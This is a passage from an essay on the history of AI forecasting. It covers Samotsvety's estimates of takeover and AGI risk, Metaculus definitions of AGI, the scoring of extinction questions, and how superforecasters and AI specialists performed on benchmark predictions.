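In the same year they met weekly to discuss *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a long report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Lifland had expected a lot of scepticism, but nearly all the members gave at least a 5% chance that power-seeking AI would disempower humanity by 2070. When he mentioned this in a review of a book by MacAskill, Peter Wildeford asked in the comments for the group's numbers. The FTX Foundation, the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed two months later, separately asked for forecasts on AGI.

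Samotsvety (2022) published the answers of 11 forecasters that September. Lifland worried that the group's ties to effective altruism had influenced the forecasters, so he also calculated results for the five who had not been highly engaged in the movement before joining Samotsvety.

| Question | All 11 | The 5 from outside effective altruism | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 | 25% | 14% | 3–91.5% |
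| Transformative AI by 2100 | 81% | 86% | 45–99.5% |
| AGI within 20 years | 32% | 26% | 10–70% |
| AGI by 2100 | 73% | 77% | 45–80% |
| Existential catastrophe if AGI arrives by 2070 | 38% | 23% | 4–98% |

The first two questions assume that no other catastrophe comes first. The outsiders gave similar dates for AGI but thought it much less dangerous. One side had only five people, so chance could explain the gap. The outsiders had also read Carlsmith's report with the others and discussed it for weeks, and several had become more involved in effective altruism since joining, so their lower figures can't be treated as those of a group with no connection to the movement.

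The method of combining forecasts matters when people disagree this much. Lifland removed the highest and lowest forecast, converted the rest to odds and took the geometric mean. If three people say 2%, 10% and 50%, their odds are 1/49, 1/9 and 1, and

$$\sqrt[3]{\tfrac{1}{49} \times \tfrac{1}{9} \times 1} \approx 0.13,$$

which is a probability of about 12%. The ordinary average of the three is 21%. A reader who sees only the headline figure of 25% learns little about a group whose members ranged from 3% to 91.5%.

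Lifland also ranked whose AI forecasts he would trust. His first choice was individuals with good general judgment who had spent a great deal of time on AI risk, such as Carlsmith and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy. Samotsvety was second, followed by superforecasters and then AI experts. He gave little weight to surveys of AI researchers or to Metaculus, where he guessed that fewer than 20% of AI forecasters had done the equivalent of reading Carlsmith's report. This ranking is surprising from someone who had reached the top of a leaderboard, because he put Carlsmith and Cotra first without requiring a scored record. He may be right that hours of study matter more on a question like this. But the Good Judgment Project found that past scores predict future scores, and no comparable evidence exists that reading long reports improves forecasts of AGI.

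A week later, elifland (2022), in *Forecasting thread*, asked readers of LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum how the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI changes with the date AGI arrives. He put the overall risk at about 50%, twice Samotsvety's estimate for an AI takeover, though his estimate covered more kinds of catastrophe.

In January 2023, the research group Epoch asked Samotsvety for new estimates for a review of forecasts of transformative AI. This time eight members used a more specific definition of AGI, adapted from Metaculus. A system would qualify if it could pass a Turing test in which the judges tried hard to expose it and its human rivals were in the top 5% for general knowledge and could consult experts. The forecasters were to follow the spirit of the definition to avoid getting stuck on odd cases. Samotsvety (2023) reported a 31% chance of AGI by 2030, 63%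 by 2050 and 81% by 2100. The members' median dates ranged from 2034 to 2060 and averaged 2041.

The group's forecast had risen from 32% by late 2042 to roughly even odds by 2041, though the group described its earlier figures as a bit lower. Members attributed the increase to more time to think and hands-on use of the latest systems. They had also moved away from general rules such as Laplace's law, which estimates a chance from how long something has gone without happening, and towards thinking through AI progress year by year. But the earlier question had asked about AI that would transform the world as profoundly as cheap substitutes for all human labour. A system might pass a hard Turing test well before that, so some of the increase may come from the change in definition.

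A wide interval around these averages reflects only how much the eight forecasters disagreed. For the year by which AGI would be 90% likely, the average was 2164, and the published 95% interval began in 2008, about 15 years before the forecasters met. The group warned that its track record came mostly from geopolitical and technology questions that resolve within 12 months, and that members interested in AI may have been more likely to take part.

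### From the forums to full-time work

Wildeford posted a link about the Good Judgment Project on LessWrong in 2013, long before he won the Astral Codex Ten contest. According to Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander often relies on Wildeford's blog, *The Power Law*, for his views of geopolitics. Wildeford kept up forecasting as a hobby throughout his career in AI policy, but this doesn't show that the hobby got him the career, since he was also active in effective altruism.

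Lifland, who practised calibration and forecast AI, helped found Sage, which made the calibration tools Quantified Intuitions and Fatebook. Sage later became known for AI Digest, which explains and demonstrates to the public what AI systems can do.

Kokotajlo's best-known forecast was *What 2026 Looks Like*, a story he posted on LessWrong in August 2021 that described year by year how he thought AI would develop. On the Astral Codex Ten Podcast, Alexander said that Kokotajlo "got it all right", and then listed exceptions. Kokotajlo expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024, but it did so in late 2022. He expected AI to beat people at the board game *Diplomacy* in 2025, but that also happened in late 2022. He was widely regarded as expecting AI progress unusually soon, yet both events happened earlier than he predicted.

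The post met one of Jotto999's conditions because Kokotajlo published it before the events. It failed another because it was a story and didn't give each event a probability, so nobody could compute a Brier score from it. Alexander had also been working with Kokotajlo for months when he gave his verdict. Readers can still check the post's dates, which they can't do with most people's AI predictions from 2021.

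OpenAI hired Kokotajlo for its policy team about a year after the post. He could say less in public there, and a promised sequel about 2027 did not appear. He left in mid-2024 after a dramatic split with the company and founded the AI Futures Project to write it. Lifland joined him, and the group published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025.

Their colleagues had different backgrounds. Jonas Vollmer is a venture capitalist whose firm had invested early in Anthropic. Thomas Larsen had run the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, and Romeo Dean had led a student AI safety team at Harvard and was learning about AI hardware. Alexander volunteered part-time from October 2024 and did some of the writing. Lifland's scored forecasting record, Kokotajlo's scenario writing and Alexander's readership had all developed around the blogs and forecasting sites, while the project's knowledge of hardware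 and policy came from outside them.

### Epoch and the Forecasting Research Institute

Epoch, founded in 2022, is best known for measuring trends such as the computing power used to train AI models. At least three of its early members took part in the forums' arguments about probabilities. Jaime Sevilla, its director, wrote the Effective Altruism Forum essay *When pooling forecasts, use the geometric mean of odds*, which Samotsvety cited for the formula it used in 2023. Tamay Besiroglu, another founder, and Matthew Barnett, who later joined the staff, had together offered the 2022 bet on AI milestones.

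Much of Epoch's work is collecting figures from published papers and estimating missing ones, which requires knowledge of machine learning and statistics rather than calibration practice. Their writing on the forums therefore doesn't explain what Epoch became. The forums' influence is easier to see in Epoch's review of AI timelines, by Keith Wynroe, David Atkinson and Sevilla. According to Future Matters' *#7*, they summarised five model-based and five judgment-based forecasts, and combined each set using weights that Epoch's members chose. Readers could enter their own weights and see the result, much as members of the 2020 thread had combined one another's curves.

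The Forecasting Research Institute, by contrast, grew out of Tetlock's academic work, including his years leading the Good Judgment Project with Mellers. Researchers in this tradition looked for a way to score forecasts on questions whose answers nobody will know for decades. Under reciprocal scoring, two panels of accurate forecasters each earn points by predicting the other panel's forecasts. In a randomised experiment, this method produced forecasts about as accurate as those from people rewarded with ordinary Brier scores. Trying to guess what a sensible stranger will conclude gives forecasters a reason to look for the truth. But if both panels have read the same articles and made the same mistake, they will agree and score well. That is a serious worry for AGI forecasts, which tend to rely on the same few reports.

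The institute and Samotsvety reached very different estimates of AI risk in 2022. Superforecasters in the institute's tournament gave a 2.13% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. A reader commenting on *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* asked how this fitted with Samotsvety's 25% for a takeover. The events differ, since a takeover need not kill anyone, but even the lowest individual estimate in Samotsvety was 3%. Half of Samotsvety's listed members were superforecasters too, so people with good records on short-range questions can still disagree about AI. Who was chosen and what they had read probably mattered more than their track records.

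### What came from elsewhere

The groups recruited people from the hobby. Hickman worked for the company nLine in 2022 and by 2023 was a data analyst at the Forecasting Research Institute. Cambeiro, an epidemiology student, became an analyst at Metaculus, and Leibowich and Bilge forecast for the Swift Centre, which sells forecasts. They could point to a public score when looking for such work. Samotsvety also kept the habit of publishing its members' individual AI forecasts, including those furthest from the group's average, so outsiders could see how weak the agreement was.

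Universities, government and a software company provided much of the platform where the hobby forecasters earned their scores. CSET started Foretell, the University of Maryland and RAND took it over, and Cultivate Labs built and ran the platform. The forecasters used an existing relative score.

The arguments about AI itself mostly came from researchers at Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith wrote his report for the organisation, and in 2020 Cotra posted her *Draft report on AI timelines* on LessWrong for comment. She estimated how much computing power it might take to train a transformative system, and when someone could afford it. Ought built Elicit into her model, so readers could work with its probabilities in the tool members had used for their own forecasts that summer. Her model could be wrong about the computing power needed even if the forecasters using it were perfectly calibrated on short-term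 questions such as next year's elections.

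## Which questions about AI the community asked, and which it left out

Samotsvety's members and participants in the 2020 LessWrong thread forecast when AGI would arrive, and Samotsvety also forecast whether it would lead to catastrophe. AI may also change wages, policing and the power of large companies, but far fewer people have tried to forecast those effects, though forecasters can put numbers on them too. One possible reason is that scored forecasting works best on yes-or-no questions with a date and a clear way to settle them, which leaves out subjects that are hard to pin down. Another is that the rationalists had worried about superintelligence since before LessWrong existed, and may have asked about what worried them.

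### From early claims to the singularity year

Players on the Foresight Exchange traded a few claims about AI, along with claims about cold fusion and married priests. Every claim needed a deadline and a judge, so whoever wrote one about AI had to specify what a machine would have to do for it to be judged true.

LessWrong's reader surveys asked for the year of the Singularity, roughly the point at which AI smarter than people starts to change the world faster than anyone can follow, but didn't say what would count as reaching it. In 2011 the median answer was 2080. Two readers who both gave that year may have been thinking of different events, so nobody will be able to score their answers as Scott Alexander could score what readers had said about Newton's *Principia*.

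### Two definitions of AGI on Metaculus

In January 2020 Anthony, presumably Metaculus co-founder Anthony Aguirre, opened the Metaculus question now titled *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested* (2020). Its original title was *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested*. He conceded that AGI is hard to define, and chose four tests with links to established benchmarks, all of which a typical college graduate could easily pass. He thought this arguably set a lower bar than a separate Metaculus question about human-machine parity.

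The site later renamed the question and ran another, on "general AI", with harder tests that only some humans need to be able to pass. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested* copies this second question and gives its terms in full.

| Question | What a single system must do | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly general | Pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | Arguably met |
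| Weakly general | Score 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas | Arguably met |
| Weakly general | Match the 75th percentile of students in SAT mathematics, working from images of the pages, after training on fewer than ten SAT exams | Score reached, training condition hard to check |
| Weakly general | Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms, with less than 100 hours of play | Apparently not met |
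| General | Pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio | No accepted demonstration |
| General | Assemble a 1:8 model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent | No accepted demonstration |
| General | Score at least 75% in every subject of MMLU and 90% on average | Average reached |
| General | Solve 90% of the interview-level coding problems in APPS with its first answer | Probably within reach |

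In a Turing test, judges converse with a machine and a person and try to tell them apart. The Loebner Prize was a contest for chatbots. A Winograd schema is a sentence like "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", where the reader has to work out what "it" refers to.

On both questions, one "unified" system must pass all four tests, so a developer can't combine four specialist programs. The system should be able to explain its reasoning on an exam problem, for example, or describe its progress while it plays the game or builds the car. Each question resolves when someone demonstrates such a system or when its developers make a confident and credible statement that it could pass. If people dispute a claim to weakly general AI, the question's author and two AI experts of his choice vote on it.

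In February 2026, Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* reported a count of the question's tests that AI had passed, made by Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI. He credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 with the SAT, which left only the Atari game. But he named three models, and the question requires one model to pass every test. A newer model could probably do everything these three did, but it might not meet the question's limit of nine SAT exams in the training data. Developers rarely reveal what they train on, and a model trained on much of the web has probably seen more than nine.

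A Metaculus user pointed out that a judge in a Turing test can identify any mainstream chatbot by asking how to make a chemical weapon, because the chatbot will refuse and lecture the judge about its principles. A developer could train a model to impersonate a person instead, but has little commercial reason to. So as companies make their chatbots better at refusing, AGI defined by this test may arrive later.

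*Montezuma's Revenge* was a sensible test to include in the AGI question in 2020, because players earn points only after long sequences of correct moves, which gives programs that learn by trial and error very little feedback. On Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021), 62 forecasters at one point expected an AI to learn the game in under 30 minutes of play by April 2026. The AGI question allows 100 hours, yet it was still open that October. Nobody earns much by teaching a leading model an old video game, so the official date for weakly general AI depends partly on whether anyone tries.

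On the "general AI" question, the Turing test and robot requirements are harder to meet than the MMLU requirement. Leading models have averaged above 90% on MMLU since 2024, although developers seldom publish a score for every subject.

### How the criteria set the date

A system meets one of these definitions only when it passes the last of the four tests. Suppose a forecaster thinks each test has an 80% chance of falling by 2030. If the tests are independent, the chance that all four fall by then is

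$$0.8^4 \approx 41\%.$$

If the same advances would let AI pass all four tests at once, the probability of passing them all is 80%. So two forecasters who agree about every test can still give very different forecasts for AGI if they disagree about how closely the tests are linked.

The table gives the median forecast dates on Metaculus for weakly general AI and general AI at four points in time. The most recent forecast, from late October 2026, has the earliest date of the four for general AI but not for weakly general AI.

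| Date of the forecast | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | not given |
| October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 |
| July 2026 | 23 August 2028 | October 2032 |
| October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 |

Between October 2025 and July 2026, the median date for weakly general AI moved ten months later, while the median for general AI moved eight months earlier. This would be odd if both forecasts depended only on how good AI was getting. One likely reason is that the easier question had come to depend on an announcement about an Atari game, and each month without one pushed the date back.

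In the October figures, the crowd put a quarter of its probability for weakly general AI before 23 September 2026, a date that had already passed. Some forecasters may have believed that an existing system qualified but that nobody had reported it. Others may not have updated their forecasts. Because the question closes in 2200, a forecast on it takes 18 years to lapse, and giving recent forecasts extra weight reduces the influence of old ones without removing it.

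Another Metaculus question asks how long after weakly general AI the first superintelligence will arrive, and the median answer is 28.1 months. Counted from September 2027, that is January 2030, ten months before the median date for general AI. Taken literally, these forecasts put superintelligence before general AI, which must be able to assemble a model car. Medians don't add up exactly, and only 357 people answered the superintelligence question, compared with about 1,900 for general AI. Still, "weakly general", "general" and "superintelligent" plainly don't describe successive stages of AI progress in these questions.

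A question with one test can also get a later forecast than a question with four. Traders on Manifold's *AGI When?*, which depends only on a high-quality adversarial Turing test, at one point expected AGI in 2046, while Manifold's copy of the four-part question has stood at 2036. The comparison is rough, because both prices have moved and a small chance of a very late date makes the average later. But traders may also imagine a tougher Turing test when it's the only thing they are forecasting.

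That leaves the pass mark open, and Matthew Barnett tried to set one in a Metaculus question. His test lasts at least two hours, and both the judges and the human contestants must have an expert's knowledge of how AI systems fail. The AI passes if at least half the judges rate it as more human than at least a fifth of the human contestants. With five human contestants, the AI passes if half the judges pick a human as the AI. Judges guessing at random among the six contestants would pick a human five times out of six, so an AI that half the judges correctly identify would still pass. Requiring five in six judges to pick a human could have led to a later forecast date.

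Readers of the Effective Altruism Forum have complained that it's unclear how many forecasters read this fine print. Someone who enters a date for their own idea of AGI is answering a different question from someone who has considered the Ferrari test. The tests are also short, so a system could pass all of them and still be unable to carry out a project that takes a person several weeks. A system that could do most office work might also fail because it couldn't handle physical objects.

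AI forecasters have responded by proposing milestones closer to the developments that concern them. In November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast when a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would arrive. Roughly, a company has one when it would rather fire all its human researchers than give up its automated ones, even if it could replace the automated ones with the best humans in the world. All six forecasters, including Kokotajlo, thought this would probably happen in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed AI development. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the six, had given it a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

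This milestone matters much more than a video game and is much harder to settle, because outsiders can't see which team a company would prefer to keep. *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), a post on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, points out that people arguing about timelines are often predicting dates for different milestones, such as automated AI research and AI that can do every digital task. The post gives automated AI research a little less than a 50% chance of arriving in 2027.

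The Metaculus wording spread despite its oddities. Samotsvety adapted it for the forecasts it gave Epoch in 2023. In its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when the first "unified" AI system that met a list of criteria would be "trained, tested, and publicly known of". The criteria included a two-hour adversarial Turing test and high competency in questions from diverse fields. The Metaculus question of January 2020 used the phrase "devised, tested, and publicly known of". The match is too close to be a coincidence. It is better evidence of influence than shared membership is, because it links a community website to a tournament run in the academic tradition of Tetlock.

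### Benchmark thresholds

Questions about test scores fit the method best, because anyone can look up the answer and no committee has to vote on it. In October 2026, 755 people were forecasting the highest score that would be reached before 2027 on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, and their median was 96.5%. Other questions were about when an AI would finish the video game *Portal 2* on its first run, or reach the main ending of *The Talos Principle* without being told the goal. Seven people had answered the *Talos Principle* question.

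Effective altruists have drawn up long lists of questions about AI benchmarks, such as whether progress would stall for four years before a model solved 30% of the interview-level problems in APPS. These questions have clear answers, but what the answers mean depends on how hard the test is, which Barnett misjudged when he bet on MATH.

### The probability of extinction

A series of Metaculus questions is about the world five years after AGI. One is whether humans will be extinct, and in October 2026 the crowd put the chance at 1%. In 2022, Samotsvety's members had put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 38% if AGI arrived by 2070. The two figures needn't conflict, because an existential catastrophe can include humanity permanently losing control of its future while people live on, and it needn't happen within five years of AGI. Readers could confuse the two if both were reported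 only as "the chance of AI doom".

Extinction also breaks the scoring rules. Nobody will award points if it happens, so a forecaster is scored only in the worlds where people survive. Let $p$ be the chance of extinction the forecaster believes and $q$ the chance she states. Her expected log score, with higher being better, is

$$(1-p)\ln(1-q).$$

Logarithmic scoring rewards honest forecasts on almost every question, but not on human extinction, because forecasters can collect points only if humanity survives. A forecaster who cared only about points would enter the lowest probability the site allows, 0.1%, even if she thought extinction likely. The crowd's forecast of 1% is above that minimum, so at least some people were not simply maximizing their points, but nobody can tell how much the incentive has lowered the figure.

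### Conditional questions about policy

A government deciding whether to restrict AI needs to know how restrictions would change the danger, but few forecasting questions address this. Metaculus users have forecast whether the group that develops the first AGI will belong to a for-profit corporation (87%) or a government project (11%), and when a "Manhattan/Apollo project toward AGI" will begin (February 2028). These forecasts concern who will hold power, but not what any policy would achieve. The AI Futures forecast for 2027 assumed no deliberate slowdown, and policymakers would also want a version that assumes one.

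Astral Codex Ten gives two reasons why prediction markets have rarely asked conditional questions. The operator has to refund everyone if the condition isn't met, and such questions attract fewer customers than sports. AI forecasters have neither problem, and the companies that sell them already offer conditional forecasts. But when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems around 2025, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts whom Scott Alexander, the blog's author, spoke to a year later expected gradual improvement but thought the systems were still worse at this than top superforecasters.

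Good conditional forecasts could also mislead. Suppose there are 100 possible futures. In 20 of them a serious accident convinces everyone that AI is dangerous, and governments impose strict limits in 15 of these 20. In the other 80 futures they impose limits in only 5. Suppose too that limits always halve the risk of catastrophe, from 20% to 10% in the dangerous futures and from 2% to 1% in the rest. Then a perfectly accurate forecaster would report

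$$\text{risk with limits} = \frac{15 \times 10\% + 5 \times 1\%}{20} \approx 7.8\%$$
$$\text{risk without limits} = \frac{5 \times 20\% + 75 \times 2\%}{80} \approx 3.1\%.$$

Limits halve the risk in every future, but they appear to more than double it because governments mostly adopt them when things are already bad. Policymakers need to know a policy's effect, and a conditional forecast shows only what tends to accompany the policy.

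### Method or prior concern

The questions about life five years after AGI allow a comparison of the two explanations, because those questions all share a site and a timetable. The figures are from October 2026.

| Five years after AGI | Answer format | Crowd's forecast | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans extinct | Yes or no | 1% | 168 |
| Mind uploading achieved | Yes or no | 4.5% | 85 |
| An AI Windfall Clause in use | Yes or no | 1% | 41 |
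| Share of people in extreme poverty | Number | 6.5% | 35 |
| World economic growth per year | Number | 7.4% | 35 |
| US inequality (Gini index) | Number | 48.7 | 29 |
| US employment as a share of population | Number | 39.7% | 28 |
| Deaths from infectious disease per 100,000 people | Number | 70.7 | 14 |

Mind uploading means copying a person's mind into a computer. A windfall clause is an AI company's promise to share extraordinary profits with the rest of the world.

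The two most popular questions ask for a yes or no, which fits the method, since moving one slider is easier than drawing a curve. But the question about the windfall clause, which concerns who gets the money, is also yes-or-no, and it drew about a quarter as many forecasters as extinction and half as many as mind uploading. Employment, poverty and inequality are among the easiest subjects in the table to settle, because statistical agencies publish figures on them regularly. Nobody could settle the extinction question as a yes. So the method can't explain why the extinction question attracted six times as many people as the one on employment. The employment forecast is dramatic enough, since the crowd expects the US rate, now close to 60%, to fall by about a third.

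Forecaster counts are crude evidence of interest in a topic. A question that opened earlier or got a link from a popular blog will have gathered more answers, and many people may skip questions about inequality because they feel unqualified to forecast it. Someone did ask about poverty after AGI on Metaculus, but few people answered.

Outside the community, the intelligence agencies used the same method, with dated questions and strict criteria, to ask about oil prices and naval clashes, and CSET used it to ask about technology and China. The method fits nearly any subject with a public record, and the choice of subject seems to depend on who writes the questions and who pays for the answers.

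People outside the rationalist community also asked when human-level AI would arrive. In 2002, four years before Overcoming Bias opened, the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor bet on whether a machine would pass a Turing test by 2029. When the first Metaculus AGI question opened, its author cited surveys that had already asked AI researchers when they expected human-level AI. In one survey, half of the researchers gave it even odds of arriving by 2040, while a fifth expected it in 2100 or later. The rationalists' interest in superintelligence is more visible in the questions about extinction and about how long it would take to get from AGI to something far beyond it.

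### What critics say is missing

Researchers who studied AI safety as a culture describe its overlapping groups as one "epistemic community", meaning people who share values and ways of producing knowledge. They identify AI forecasting as one of its four core sites, alongside forums and career advice, safety research, and prize competitions. In their account, these sites reinforce one another. For example, a student reads on the forums that AI might threaten humanity, takes career advice from the same circle, and joins a company or institute where the idea shapes her work. Money from sympathetic donors sustains the cycle. The researchers argue that outsiders need to understand this culture before they can weigh its claims, which now influence how governments think about AI.

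Much of the history of AI forecasting fits this account. Lifland and Kokotajlo, for instance, moved from the forums and forecasting sites to an organisation that publishes forecasts, and several of the sites had effective altruist funders. But the researchers chose to describe this one community in depth and not the parallel ones, including the "AI ethics" researchers and campaigners who emphasise the harm AI already does, so their work can't show whether forecasters with other interests would have asked better questions. The community's beliefs could also be correct even if its culture reinforces them.

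Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* makes a related complaint about safety research, that researchers and funders who live and work in the same few buildings may mistake groupthink for truth, and a handful of ideas can come to dominate. Transformer's own main funder is Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024. The article is about laboratories and nonprofits rather than forecasting sites, but its concern applies to those sites most directly in the choice of questions, since a scoring rule can expose bad forecasts only on questions that someone thought to write.

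Critics of AI safety want more attention to harms that fall on particular groups, such as wrongful arrests after a faulty face match, and to who gains and loses from automation. Forecasters have neglected the arrests partly because no agency publishes a reliable yearly count of them, so forecasts can't be scored. Question writers could instead count lawsuits or newspaper reports, but those numbers also rise when lawyers and reporters pay more attention. Inequality and employment have good statistics, so their neglect must come mostly from a lack of interest or money.

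The gap on labour began to close when two philanthropies, Renaissance Philanthropy and the Schultz Family Foundation, funded Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub*. An accompanying tournament offered $35,000 in prizes on 93 questions about jobs, wages, training and the use of AI at work. Forecasters there expect US employment to fall by about 3% by 2035, while the government projects that it will grow by about 3% over the decade. They expect the occupations most exposed to AI to shrink by 17.2%. In October 2026 the typical question had 27 active human forecasters, which may be enough for a useful median but is far fewer than the 1,800 people forecasting weakly general AI.

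### Whether extinction probabilities should guide policy

In 2024 the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that probabilities of extinction from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. Insurers can estimate the chance of a car crash because they have records of millions of drivers. Astronomers can estimate the chance of a catastrophic asteroid strike, which no one has ever witnessed, because they understand the physics. Forecasters of AI extinction have neither comparable past cases nor an accepted theory, so they rely on judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor think governments need better grounds than that before restricting people's freedom. They prefer policies that would be worth having whether the risk is large or negligible.

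Forecasts of threats to humanity face a stronger objection than false precision, because forecasters disagree by factors of ten or more and no track record can settle who is right. If humanity faced 300 independent threats, its chance of escaping them all would be about 5% if each had a 1% chance of happening, and about 74% if each had a 0.1% chance. A forecaster would need a sample of roughly this size before the outcomes began to separate the two estimates, and humanity has no such sample.

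Forecasters usually reply that refusing to give a number doesn't remove the judgment. Whether a government pauses AI development or does nothing, its choice implies an assumption about how large the risk is. Stating a probability at least lets others see that assumption and challenge it. It can also expose a contradiction, as it did in Kokotajlo's extinction estimates.

Forecasters can also point out that policy seldom needs an exact figure, and that even Aguirre thought the difference between 1% and 10% could matter. This defense is weaker than it seems, because estimates of the probability of extinction differ by that much. Forecasters have the least evidence that their numbers are right in the range where those numbers matter most to policy.

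The two sides are closer on what to do. Mowshowitz's post treats superintelligence in 2027 as a real possibility but less likely than not, and concludes that a plan is bad if it fails either when AI arrives that soon or when it takes longer. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept that reasoning while rejecting the odds behind it. The two sides would still disagree about drastic measures, such as halting development of the most advanced systems, which make sense only if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor have the better case that a forecaster's number isn't enough to justify such measures, though it can still be a fair way to begin the argument.

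### Why important questions are hard to write

Lifland had forecast on Metaculus since March 2020 and on GJ Open and Foretell since the middle of that year, and he struggled to think of cases where the crowd's forecasts had changed an important decision about AI. One obstacle he described was a shortage of questions that could affect such decisions.

In his view, an important question targets a disagreement, so that its answer would change what people do. It should resolve soon, so that forecasters get quick feedback and everyone learns which side understands the world better. A generalist should be able to forecast it well after modest study, and it should require more reasoning than extending a trend line.

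AI questions tend to fail at least one of these tests. A question about next year's score on a benchmark settles quickly, but Lifland complained that most of the ones he tried in a Metaculus tournament on AI progress mainly tested whether he could draw a sensible curve around the existing trend. Open Philanthropy backed the tournament, and each question drew only 25 to 35 forecasters and hardly any discussion. A question about when transformative AI will arrive addresses a real disagreement, but a forecaster needs to do something like the work of a long report before her first answer means much, and readers have little reason to trust a date given without an explanation.

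Lifland suggested finding someone whose median date for transformative AI is 2030 and someone whose median is after 2100, and having them search for the earliest event to which they assign different probabilities. This can be hard, because people with opposite views of the 2040s may expect much the same of next year. Yudkowsky and Christiano had tried something similar and settled on a question about the Mathematical Olympiad, which was a weak test of their larger dispute.

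The leaderboards made matters worse because most sites counted every question about equally, whatever its importance, so the best way to climb was to spend a little time on many questions. Lifland spent several months forecasting every Metaculus question due to resolve within a year and a half. He later thought he should have studied a few important ones in depth. He also noticed that when he explained his reasoning, the crowd moved towards his forecast and his advantage shrank, which gave him an incentive to keep his reasoning to himself. When the AI tournament began to require three comments from each entrant, most people wrote a few uninformative words.

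He proposed giving important questions more weight in rankings and prizes, perhaps by letting users rate each question's importance. Those ratings would come from the same users who had chosen questions about extinction over questions about employment.

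## How these forecasters did on AI, and whether their forecasts were useful

Superforecasters earned their title mostly on questions about politics and war. By 2026, enough questions about AI had been resolved to show how much of that skill carried over, and the results are discouraging. Superforecasters expected AI to improve far more slowly than it did. AI specialists also underestimated its progress, though by less, while *AI 2027* overestimated it.

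### Superforecasters against specialists

The clearest comparison comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 specialists in AI, pandemics, nuclear war and other threats. They forecast first alone, then in teams within their own group, and then in mixed teams, where each group could try to persuade the other. Some questions covered the period up to 2100, and others would be resolved within a few years.

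Four of the early questions were about AI. Three asked for the best score on a benchmark, and the fourth was about the Mathematical Olympiad. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) reported the average probability that each group had given to the actual outcomes.

| Question | Superforecasters | AI specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
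| Best score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Best score on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| AI wins Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The median superforecaster expected AI to win an Olympiad gold medal in 2035, and the median specialist in 2030. It happened in July 2025, less than three years after the tournament ended, so the superforecasters had expected a wait more than four times as long as the actual one. On the scale Christiano used for his Olympiad bet with Yudkowsky, Yudkowsky's 16% forecast scores 2.8 bits better than the superforecasters' 2.3%.

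The four misses are weaker evidence of poor forecasting than four independent misses would be, because they share a cause. Language models got better at tests faster than almost anyone expected, and a forecaster who failed to foresee that would get all four questions wrong. Across the tournament's settled questions on all subjects, the institute found no significant difference in accuracy between superforecasters and specialists. So the results are good evidence that superforecasters misjudged AI, but not that they forecast badly in general.

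The two groups also disagreed about extinction. The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would wipe out humanity by 2100, and the median AI specialist gave 3%. Months of argument barely narrowed the gap. The benchmark results don't settle the disagreement either, because the institute found no clear link between participants' short-run accuracy and how much long-run risk they saw.

Yudkowsky raised the Olympiad miss in the comments on Marcus Abramovitch's *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* (2026), a post that started a long dispute about money. He asked what had gone wrong with Open Philanthropy's attempt to buy superforecasts about AI, and whether anyone had fixed it. Another commenter suspected that the superforecasters had relied on comparison classes, and that most people are bad at choosing one for AGI. Yudkowsky said he had no better explanation,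 and that the people hired had somehow turned out to have no detailed view of AI. Someone else pointed out that financial markets hadn't valued Nvidia or OpenAI highly before 2022 either, so perhaps only people at the centre of the field could have foreseen what was coming.

The same underestimate appeared in a study of biological weapons, where it matters more. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the institute asked 46 experts and 22 superforecasters about human-caused epidemics that kill more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the yearly risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if an AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most expected that to happen after 2030, but a follow-up test found that an OpenAI model had apparently already done it.

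### The expert panel

The institute now also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, which questions the same people repeatedly so researchers can see whose forecasts prove accurate. It began in 2025 with 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from AI companies, 68 economists and 119 people who work on policy. Sixty superforecasters and a sample of the public answer the same questions.

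Early signs suggest the tournament's pattern is repeating. The institute wrote in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Josh Rosenberg, its chief executive, has said he is "underwhelmed" by both experts and superforecasters on AI capabilities. He thinks documenting the error was useful, but he would rather be able to tell people which experts to trust. The institute is using LEAP to look for such experts.

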